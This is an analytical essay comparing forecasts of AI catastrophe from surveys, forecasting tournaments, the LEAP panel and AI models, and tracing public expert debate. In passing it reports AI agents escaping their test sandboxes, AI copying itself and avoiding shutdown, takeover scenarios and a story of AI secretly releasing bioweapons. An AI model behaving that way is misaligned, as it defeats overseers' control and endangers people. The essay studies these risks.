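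Her argument works for the high answers but is less convincing for those near the median, because the people in Karger's study did something very similar to what she finds hard to imagine. As far as she knows, the effect has appeared only once, and the "1 in X" format might itself make people's answers too low. Somebody should try both formats on AI researchers. Until then, it is safer to read "5%" as "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out" than as a measurement.

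It is also unclear what respondents mean by catastrophe, as Grace admits. The direct questions covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, and some respondents wrote comments about dangers other than extinction, so they may put the risk of everybody dying well below 5%. Newspapers misreport the survey when they shorten the question to "extinction", because it didn't measure that risk separately.

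Critics also point to the survey's funding. Scientific American links the survey to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and increasingly treats AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Grace answers that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone. Much of the money goes to paying respondents, so that people with no special interest will take part. She says it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing bias and then reintroduce it to please the funders.

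Bias in AI Impacts' surveys seems more likely to come from the choice of questions than from the funders. People who worry about AI chose what to ask, and sincere people can write leading questions without pressure from a sponsor. AI Impacts' best protection is to ask about the same thing in several ways and publish every version, including the ones that make the results look inconsistent. Its critics found many of their best examples in its own papers.

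The last objection is that even a perfect sample of AI researchers would have no special skill at prediction. Grace accepts this. She calls researchers' forecasts "inconsistent and unreliable" and says people should treat them as rough estimates. But she argues that governments have to guess what AI will do anyway when they decide whether to regulate it. A minister making that decision would be better off knowing what thousands of fairly well-informed people think than relying on whoever happens to be in the room.

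## What forecasting panels show

Forecasting panels can give ministers more than rough estimates. In most surveys, people answer once and nobody checks their answers. Panel organisers give each question a deadline and a rule for settling it, question the same people many times, ask for written reasons and often pay for accuracy.

The rules for resolving forecasting questions can be strict. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes a question about whether the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the forecasting round closed, the US government suspended all foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension didn't count because the question covered only initial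 releases, and Anthropic had already released both models.

Organisers who pay for accuracy need a scoring rule that rewards honesty. Under one common rule, the penalty is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If a forecaster believes an event has a 20% chance and says so, her expected penalty is 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2², or 0.16. Saying 50% to look cautious raises it to 0.25, and saying 0% to look bold raises it to 0.2. This works well for questions about next year, but it doesn't help with human extinction, because no forecaster would be alive to be paid for predicting it correctly.

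Panels also share some of the weaknesses of surveys. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists selection and framing among the known biases of expert surveys. Exact wording helps reduce framing bias, but the choice of panelists can still introduce selection bias.

### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for 169 people. Some were superforecasters, and others were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or other dangers. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of forecasting and discussion, with rewards for accurate forecasts and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was to combine experts' knowledge with superforecasters'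 skill to produce estimates that everyone could accept.

The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Individual forecasts differed far more than these medians. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of forecasts ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) reports "minimal convergence of beliefs" between experts and superforecasters after months of paid argument, with the widest disagreement about AI. The experts were also more worried about all dangers combined. The median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1% (*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*).

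### Eight weeks of argument

Perhaps people had not engaged seriously enough with the other side. The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with 22 people, chosen because they disagreed. The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two experts. The worried group had eleven experts, whom the institute found through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

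The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks in which sceptics and worried participants read, wrote forecasts and argued online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant 31. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said that something other than the arguments had changed their numbers. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap.

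The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change somebody's mind. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. But the institute expected one of the top cruxes to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair's forecasts, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

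To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a worried forecaster at 20% would go to 24% if METR found such abilities and to 16% if it didn't, while a sceptic at 0.12% would go to 0.66% or 0.06%. If METR found the abilities, both would be more worried, but the gap between them would grow from about 20 to about 23 percentage points.

The sceptics and the worried participants already agreed about how capable AI would become, which many people assume is the main dispute. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median worried participant gave 88%. They differed over what would follow. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force that determines the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

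The two groups' forecasts were closest when the question covered a thousand years and a wider range of bad outcomes, including extinction, huge falls in population and very low well-being. The sceptics' median was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. Many of the sceptics found their own forecasts worryingly high, which suggests they were not complacent.

The two groups disagreed partly about how to reason. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from what happened to large mammals when a more intelligent species arrived on their continent. The worried group was also more willing to trust an argument with many steps. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's post, one reader argued that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade careful people with good records is a strong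 sign that the worried group's argument is wrong too. Another reader answered that anyone who predicts a break with history needs a longer argument than someone who predicts more of the same.

Both readers have a point. Needing more steps doesn't reflect badly on the worried group, but their argument can fail at each step. The project was also very small, and the institute chose participants because they disagreed, so the 20% and the 0.12% don't measure how common either view is. The project is mainly useful as a test of persuasion. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) reports the results in the journal *Risk Analysis*, with a subtitle about "the limits of adversarial collaboration".

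### A panel that meets every month

In June 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which is due to run through 2028. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a carefully chosen group of 339 experts: 119 people who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry and 68 economists. Twenty of those in industry work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. Narayanan, who compares AI to electricity, co-wrote the report, so more than one camp is represented among its writers.

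In LEAP's first three rounds, the experts disagreed widely, but their professions were a poor predictor of their views. The institute compared the professions with each other 408 times and found statistically significant differences in 32 cases, when chance alone would produce about 20. This gives little support to the assumption, which people often make, that economists doubt AI and company employees believe in it.

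In April and May 2026 the panel forecast when AGI would arrive, using the demanding definition given earlier, which includes a limit on cost. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

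The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying the 80% chance of that by the 50% chance that AGI then arrives by 2050 gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The same method gives about 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, so the chance reaches 50% sometime in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the medians for the two parts may come from different people.

Because the panelists answer repeatedly, the institute can track how their views change. In 2025 and again in 2026, they rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale on which credit cards score 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89. These averages include only the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, so the increases came from people changing their estimates rather than from different people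 responding.

### What the 23% measured

The institute asked LEAP's experts what percentage of panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that a "rapid" scenario best matched what had happened. In that scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outdoes every human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. The average answer was 23%. The introduction to LEAP's first results reported this as a 23% chance of the scenario happening by 2030, although the experts had not been asked how likely it was.

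Two people with very different beliefs can give the same answer to that question. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 10% chance of rapid progress. She expects 95% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% to choose it if it doesn't. Her best answer is 0.1 × 95 + 0.9 × 15, or 23%. Ben thinks there is a 50% chance, but he also thinks the panel will be reluctant to call progress rapid, so he expects 40% to choose "rapid" if it happens and 6% if it doesn't. His best answer is 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 6, which is also 23%.

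The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, credits another critic, Yarrow Bouchard, with noticing the mistake. Titotal thinks many panelists probably misread the question too, because the description of the scenarios was three and a half pages long. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading it. That makes the number hard to interpret even when it is labeled correctly.

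The institute corrected its wording but defended the question, arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, whereas anyone can count the panel's votes and score the forecasts. titotal accepted this but thought the institute should also have asked for the experts' own probabilities, which is surely right. The disputed question was one of 18. The AGI forecast also depends on a panel vote, but there the institute asked for the probability that a majority would agree, so the 80% is a probability.

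### How likely is a catastrophe?

LEAP's ninth round, held between 19 May and 10 June 2026, covered catastrophic risk. It defined a catastrophe as AI directly causing, within five years, the deaths of more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of that period. With today's population, that means more than 800 million deaths. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports median expert forecasts of 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100.

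This differs from an existential catastrophe, because it includes disasters from which civilisation would recover and leaves out a bloodless, permanent takeover by machines.

The panelists also gave separate estimates for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. Slow progress means AI remains a capable assistant, while rapid progress means it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. For 2050, the median expert put the chance of catastrophe at 1% if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. For 2100, the estimates were 2% and 10%.

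The panelists thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters, who gave AI extinction such a low probability in 2022, gave this 70%, and the public gave it 35%. The panelists mostly had in mind cyberattacks and failures of power grids and other critical systems. Some thought AI was unlikely to kill a tenth of humanity partly because they expected these smaller disasters to push governments to act first.

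The panel also considered an outcome closer to what worries Deniz, the invented man from the first section who distrusts AI's owners. If progress is rapid, the median expert saw roughly a 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. No such change would count towards the 5%.

### Fifty-nine safety leaders

In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk polled the people due to attend, mostly leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety. Fifty-nine agreed to have their answers published. Their median estimate of the chance of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" was 25%, and their mean was 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. The lowest estimate appears to be about the same as the median expert's in LEAP.

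| Who answered | When | What they forecast | Median chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 3% |
| Sceptical group | 2023 | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | 0.12% |
| Worried group | 2023 | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | 20% |
| LEAP experts | 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 5% |
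| AI safety leaders | 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 25% |

Some of the gap arises because LEAP's 2% is a forecast for 2050 and the leaders' 25% is for 2100. LEAP's forecast for 2100 is 5%, so comparing the same year cuts the difference from about twelve-fold to five-fold.

Estimates also depend on how the outcome is defined. The same tournament superforecasters, given the same deadline, put the chance of catastrophe from all causes at nine times the chance of extinction. One of the safety leaders put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, most of which LEAP's question would miss. The leaders' question also didn't mention AI, so it covered nuclear war and engineered diseases. But LEAP's definition includes terrible events from which humanity would recover, and the leaders' question doesn't. Some of these differences would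 raise the leaders' estimates relative to LEAP's and others would lower them, and nobody can say how much of the gap would remain if both groups answered the same question.

The choice of participants probably affects the forecasts most. In the 2023 project, both groups forecast the same event by the same date, yet one group's estimate was about 170 times the other's. The leaders had chosen to attend a summit on existential risk, and most had built careers on the belief that the danger is real. One critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly for sharing a set of views and had given them influential memos to read. One of the organisers agreed that this had an effect but thought the critic overstated it, since many attendees would have considered these questions before the survey.

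People who study a danger for years may know more about it, so selection doesn't show that the leaders are wrong. But 25% is the median estimate of people at one meeting, and a newspaper that reported it as what "AI experts" believe would mislead its readers.

### Forecasts by AI models

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing weekly catastrophe forecasts from AI models in its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). According to the institute, each model runs its own web searches and submits probabilities with a short explanation. The published figure is the median of four models, which at launch were GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro.

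Using the same threshold of a tenth of the population, the models forecast a 0.47% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by the end of 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The 2050 and 2100 figures are more than double LEAP's medians. The four forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for Astra.

There is some reason to take the models' forecasts seriously. In July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting test, and a model can answer hundreds of questions without fatigue or boredom. But the test can only include questions whose answers are already known. For models, as for superforecasters, a good record on elections and prices is little evidence of accuracy about extinction. The models also learn from human writing and can look up people's forecasts, so four models may agree because they read the same posts.

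### How past forecasts turned out

By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that superforecasters and experts both badly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts 8.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Across four AI tests, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

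Experts and superforecasters made the opposite mistake about climate technology, where they overestimated progress. Experts had expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts had expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters 0.32 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million.

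Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both easily beat educated members of the public. However, the typical forecaster did worse than two simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the existing trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than the typical forecaster, but it did not beat extending the trend.

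In October 2026, Todd compared forecasts with another 18 months of results. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI most, while experts had done better but had still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. Reading their "six months" as six to eighteen months would have been quite accurate. Superforecasters also underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

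Todd also scored his own forecasts. In 2025 he expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. Todd belongs to LEAP and had already argued publicly that AGI might arrive by 2030, so he has some interest in showing that sceptics underestimated the pace of progress. But he reports his own misses just as plainly.

Mathematics produced the largest errors. In late 2024, AI researchers' median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Problems, in about 2054. In August and September 2025, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts a slightly easier question, whether AI would solve such a problem or substantially assist in solving it. The median expert gave this a 60% chance by 2040. A quarter of them gave at least 81%, and another quarter 30% or less. If the median expert's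 60% were spread evenly over the period, the chance by the end of 2026 would be only about 5%.

*AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) lists the Navier–Stokes problems and the Riemann hypothesis among those that mathematicians resolved in 2026 with substantial help from AI. The researchers' 2024 median forecast for this milestone was about 28 years too late.

One group did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals, who made forecasts for the end of 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a maths benchmark, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were slightly too high on one programming test and 20 points too low on a hacking test. They expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the total was $30.4 billion. They expected 2%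 of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

Three-quarters of these forecasters gave more than a 10% chance that very advanced AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome. Their results are only weak evidence that worried people understand AI better, because these forecasters had to predict about one year ahead, while the tournament's participants had to predict nearly three, and a recent trend is a much better guide over one year. Within the group, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 did no better than those who expected them later.

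### From capabilities to catastrophe

Forecasters who were so wrong about AI's capabilities may be just as wrong about its effects on us. The simplest way to check is to correct the known error and see how their estimates change. LEAP's median expert gave a 2% chance of catastrophe by 2050 overall and 5% if progress to 2030 is rapid. For 2100, rapid progress raises the chance from 5% to 10%. The tournament's superforecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at somewhat over 1.5% if AGI or something similarly transformative arrives by 2070, more than four times their estimate without that assumption.

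By their own judgment, then, forecasters who learn that they have underestimated AI should raise their estimates by a factor of about two to four. An increase of that size matters a great deal when the estimates concern hundreds of millions of deaths, but it would still leave them well below the safety leaders' 25%.

This correction still relies on the same people's judgement about what powerful AI would do. The sceptics of 2023 expected the world to change slowly, which could have led them to underestimate both AI capabilities and the risk of catastrophe. If so, doubling or quadrupling their estimates would not be enough. But forecasters would have done better on hydrogen and carbon capture if they had expected slower change, and as Todd points out, most of them correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. To kill a tenth of humanity, AI would need more than software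 capabilities. It would also have to overcome the people trying to stop it and act in the physical world, where change has so far been slower.

The sceptics gave low estimates even though they already saw a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. AI proofs of famous theorems came sooner than they probably expected, but these do little to show that machines will acquire lethal goals or that society will fail to respond. The incidents in which agents broke out of their tests are more relevant, because the sceptics had said that demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would change their estimates. But those incidents did not demonstrate the crux they named, an AI that can copy itself and avoid being shut down.

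Aaronson recalls that computer scientists used to find it especially implausible that a superintelligence would emerge from a hacker's basement without warning. They expected many warning signs first. The signs did come first, which is mildly reassuring about sudden catastrophe, but they are useful only if somebody acts on them. In explaining their forecasts, LEAP's panelists disagreed about whether anyone would.

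In the tournament, the correlation between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their belief in each long-run risk was close to zero and never statistically significant. This result gives no reason to dismiss the sceptics for being wrong about the Mathematical Olympiad, or to trust them more about extinction because of their record on other questions. However, only 38 questions were scored, so the analysis could have missed a real but modest connection.

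The forecasts of catastrophe will be very hard to score. Suppose one person gives a 0.3% chance of catastrophe by 2030 and another gives 3%, ten times as much. If 2030 passes without one, the first person will have given that outcome a 99.7% chance and the second 97%. This favours the first forecast by a ratio of only 1.03 to 1, which should hardly change anyone's mind.

Smaller disasters offer a better test of the panel's forecasts. LEAP's experts gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and a 25% chance that this event, if it happens, will come by 2031. That implies roughly a 16% chance by 2031. If several such events happen before then, the panel will have underestimated AI's dangers as well as its abilities. If none happens, that will be only weak evidence that the experts were too worried, because they thought this outcome was more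 likely.

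## How experts came to argue about this in public

Most people have never read a forecasting panel's report and learn what experts think about superintelligence from interviews, open letters and resignations, where the most alarmed and most scornful experts get the most attention. For a long time, AI researchers said little about the subject publicly. When a group of prominent researchers examined it in 2009, they suggested reassuring the public.

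### The panel at Asilomar

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who was then president of the AAAI, asked colleagues to think about the long-term effects of their work. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar, California, where biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the dangers of genetic engineering. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Andrew Ng, Thomas Dietterich and Oren Etzioni, all three of whom later criticised public alarm about AI.

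In the interim report *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) describe "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about people losing control of intelligent systems on a large scale. The group that discussed these ideas suggested telling the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explaining why scientists felt comfortable.

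The report contains very little of that explanation. The closest it comes is a remark that AI had advanced gracefully, even disappointingly slowly, whereas the biologists of 1975 had faced a sudden breakthrough. Slow progress was a good reason in 2009 not to expect superintelligence soon, but it has no bearing on whether people could control a superintelligence. The panel was also offering to reassure the public about an "intelligence explosion" while some of its own members still wanted research to define the term better and find out how likely such an event was.

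The panel did better on nearer dangers. Its members wanted research on how to check what complex systems might do and warned that future malware could learn and reason about its victims, although the chairs did not yet know of any such case.

Selman, the panel's co-chair, recalls in his slides *Intelligence Explosion* that in 2009 the warnings came from outside AI and struck the panel as alarmist. Five years later, he writes, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machines were at last starting to see and hear. He adds that the field had not predicted this advance, and that many researchers had given up on neural networks before the networks succeeded. Horvitz arranged for others to continue the panel's inquiry in a much longer project, which he traces back to the panel in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2014).

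### Bostrom's book and the population of Mars

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* took the argument to a much larger audience in 2014. Elon Musk recommended the book on Twitter that August and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. Neither man was an AI researcher, and that irritated some researchers in the field.

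One of them was Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before moving to the Chinese search company Baidu. According to Robohub's *The case against killer robots* (2015), he said in a February 2015 interview that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Both might be serious problems in hundreds of years, but he didn't know how to work on them productively now. He put it more briefly in *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, saying "We haven't even landed on the planet yet!"

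Ng allowed that some AI might turn evil one day, but people often quote his famous joke as if it showed that superintelligence is impossible or harmless. His view, like that of Marta, one of the invented people in the first section, depends on when superintelligence would arrive.

Splinter's *The case against killer robots* has the full interview, in which Ng explains why he expected a long wait. Translation programs had been trained on more parallel Chinese and English text than any person could read in a lifetime, yet they translated far worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. Ng concluded that human-level AI would need significantly different ideas. He may well have been right, but one of the most important new ideas, the network design behind today's chatbots, arrived only two years later.

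Stuart Russell answered in *Human Compatible* with a different Mars comparison: a project to move everybody there, with no thought given to what they would breathe. Whether Ng or Russell has the better analogy depends on how long preparation takes. If learning to control a superintelligence takes 30 years and the machine is 200 years away, researchers can safely ignore the problem for 170 years. If the machine is 20 years away, they are already ten years late. Ng spoke about the arrival date and hardly at all about the preparation. (Etzioni's dispute with Dafoe and Russell over his poll, the following year, had a similar gap.)

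### Twenty-two words in 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. David Krueger, an AI researcher then at Cambridge, had proposed a single sentence because more people could agree to it than to a long letter.

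Hundreds of people signed, including more than a hundred professors of AI and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed, but Yann LeCun, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award with them for work on neural networks, did not. Horvitz and Selman also signed, fourteen years after their panel had suggested reassuring people.

The sentence gives no probability, date or mechanism, and it doesn't mention superintelligence. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 1% could sign it, as could someone who put it at 90% or who mainly feared that terrorists would use AI to design a virus. The signatures therefore show that many leading researchers no longer considered the danger too silly to mention, but not how likely they thought it was.

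Critics mostly attacked the signers. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on AI's social harms, objected to hearing such warnings from the "same people who have poured billions of dollars into these companies". Others asked why people who feared extinction were still funding AI research. Human Rights Watch wanted scientists to concentrate on known harms. Some critics addressed the claim itself, pointing to failed predictions about self-driving cars. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, replied that societies can manage several risks at once.

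### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, quote his post on X, which said that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He denied that this was a marketing stunt. He wrote that executives and senior researchers chose their words to sound sensible in the press but expressed fear in private.

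Coxon had worked in AI research for about three years, first at OpenAI and then for roughly four months at Anthropic, according to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026). His post had more than 150 million views within days.

Coxon's main claim was about what AI developers believe, so other developers could confirm or deny it. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, confirmed it. He wrote of the chance that AI kills everyone, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He added that he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but that it did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another team leader there, wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned.

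These posts are good evidence of their writers' views but weaker evidence of what "the people building AI" think. All three writers worked for the same company, and people who join a company that talks about this danger probably take it more seriously to begin with. A confidential survey of staff at several companies would be much better evidence. Reporters also introduced mistakes. One account of a BBC interview with Hinton on 9 September attributes Hubinger's 10% figure to Coxon.

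In that interview Hinton said that 10% didn't seem unreasonable, but that nobody knew how to make a proper estimate. He also said he now thought a catastrophe could come in perhaps ten years or less, rather than the 30 to 50 he had once expected. Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher from the survey section, went further that week, saying he now saw a "meaningful risk" of permanently losing control of AI "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

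The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, disagreed. On 10 September he told a defence conference that it was easy to get caught in a "doom loop", according to Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026). He thought fears about jobs, data centres and change in general had "coalesced in one well-written tweet". This may explain why the post spread so far, but a fear that is popular for bad reasons can still be correct. Michael also argued that the free market, cooperation between companies and work with the government could reduce the harms. That argument addresses the danger, but not Hubinger's point that nobody yet has a technical plan for such cooperation to carry out.

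Six days later Hinton briefed a group of US senators. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) quotes his warning that an AI might work out subgoals that made it want to get rid of people, which is again the argument about instrumental convergence.

### Numbers that their authors call guesses

People soon lined these estimates up as if they were bids in an auction. They describe different events over different periods:

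| Who | When | What might happen | By when | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | within a decade | over 10% |
| Jensen Huang, head of Nvidia | September 2026 | the end of the world | 2030 | 0% |
| Geoffrey Irving | October 2026 | everyone dies because of AI smarter than people | no date | about 50% |
| Hinton | October 2026 | AI causes human extinction | within a few decades | 10–20% |
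| Christiano | November 2026 | an AI takeover | next year | about 10% |

Irving was chief scientist of Britain's AISI and earlier worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he calls for a pause in AI development and says that what people do in the next two to ten years will decide the outcome. His 50% reflects several fundamental debates about AI that are unresolved and that he doesn't expect anyone to resolve in time. He doesn't claim the figure is precise.

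However, open questions don't automatically imply a 50% chance of disaster. Suppose three questions are so open that each has an even chance of turning out badly, independently of the others. The chance of disaster is 12.5% if all three have to turn out badly, but 87.5% if any one of them is enough. To defend a 50% estimate, Irving has to show both that the questions are open and how they combine.

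Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto over three evenings from 9 November. When he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September, he said that the industry, "including OpenAI", was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes his opening claim that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he meant that AI systems would be pursuing goals and running things, and a president would be no more able to stop them than an ordinary person could stop the US military. His definition doesn't require any deaths, though he thought it reasonably likely that many people would die.

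Gibbs (2026) reports in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* that he also told the audience that the most likely cause of death for most of them was "an AI accident". Wells's subtitle changed this to a stronger claim, "AI will probably kill most of us". If 30% of people died because of AI, 25% of cancer and the rest of many other things, AI would be the most likely single cause, yet 70% of people would die of something else. Even so, Christiano's version is an extraordinary claim for a board member to make, because it ranks AI above cancer, which causes roughly a quarter of deaths in Canada.

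The 10% figure for next year comes from *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). Christiano, interviewed as a private citizen in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), gave a one-in-three chance that within a year, if nobody slows down, superintelligence will be powerful enough to overthrow the government. If the two figures describe the same period and assumptions, they imply that such a system would take over about 30% of the time. Christiano also said that no single current approach had better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. This is compatible with 30% if companies combine several approaches or get lucky.

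LeCun, at the other end of the debate, isn't worried "at all" that AI will wipe out humanity, according to Forlini (2026) in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. The "zero concerns" in the headline were about that year's incidents of agents escaping their tests. LeCun said the agents had done exactly what people asked of them, inside "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, and that better engineering would have prevented the incidents. That diagnosis is reasonable, but it supports his confidence about superintelligence only if engineers can also build a sandbox that holds something much cleverer than they are, or give it objectives that make a sandbox unnecessary.

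Hinton has been the most open about how uncertain these numbers are. In August he told CNN that anyone who offers such a probability is "just making a wild guess" (quoted in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*). In October he told the Guardian that he wasn't predicting anything and only wanted to convey that something very serious might really happen. 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026) repeats his example that nobody would get into a car after hearing that it had a 10% chance of rolling over.

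The example works only if the 10% figure has some basis, since people do get into cars with a one-in-a-million chance of rolling over. Hinton also told the BBC that it would be silly to say the chance was only 1%. But if nobody knows how to estimate the chance, nobody can rule out 1%. LEAP's median expert gave 2% by 2050 for a somewhat different catastrophe. Hinton may have meant that nobody has good grounds for being so confident of safety.

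### "It sounds like science fiction"

Much of the argument has been about the people giving the warnings, or about whether anyone should discuss the warnings. These objections can be true without making the scenario less likely.

The oldest objection is that superintelligence scenarios come from novels and films. The 2009 panel set out to discuss fears "popularized in science fiction for decades". According to Wennerberg's *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (2026), the technology critic Paris Marx calls the apocalypse a "science fictional storyline".

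A critic who dismisses the danger as science fiction would have to show that people believe in it because of the stories. The history suggests otherwise. Good and Turing were working scientists, and Good advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*, so in that case the ideas went from science into fiction. Resemblance to a story is also poor evidence about the future. H. G. Wells wrote about atomic bombs, which were built three decades after his 1914 novel, and about a time machine, which no one has built.

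Stories can still distort people's estimates, as AI Impacts' question about losing control of AI seems to have done. Wennerberg quotes an AI Futures Project scenario in which AI secretly infects almost everyone with a dozen biological weapons, then uses drones to kill the survivors. Each added detail makes such a story easier to picture but less likely to come true exactly as told. It's sensible to distrust one's reaction to the scenario, but the general argument about losing control of AI doesn't depend on its details.

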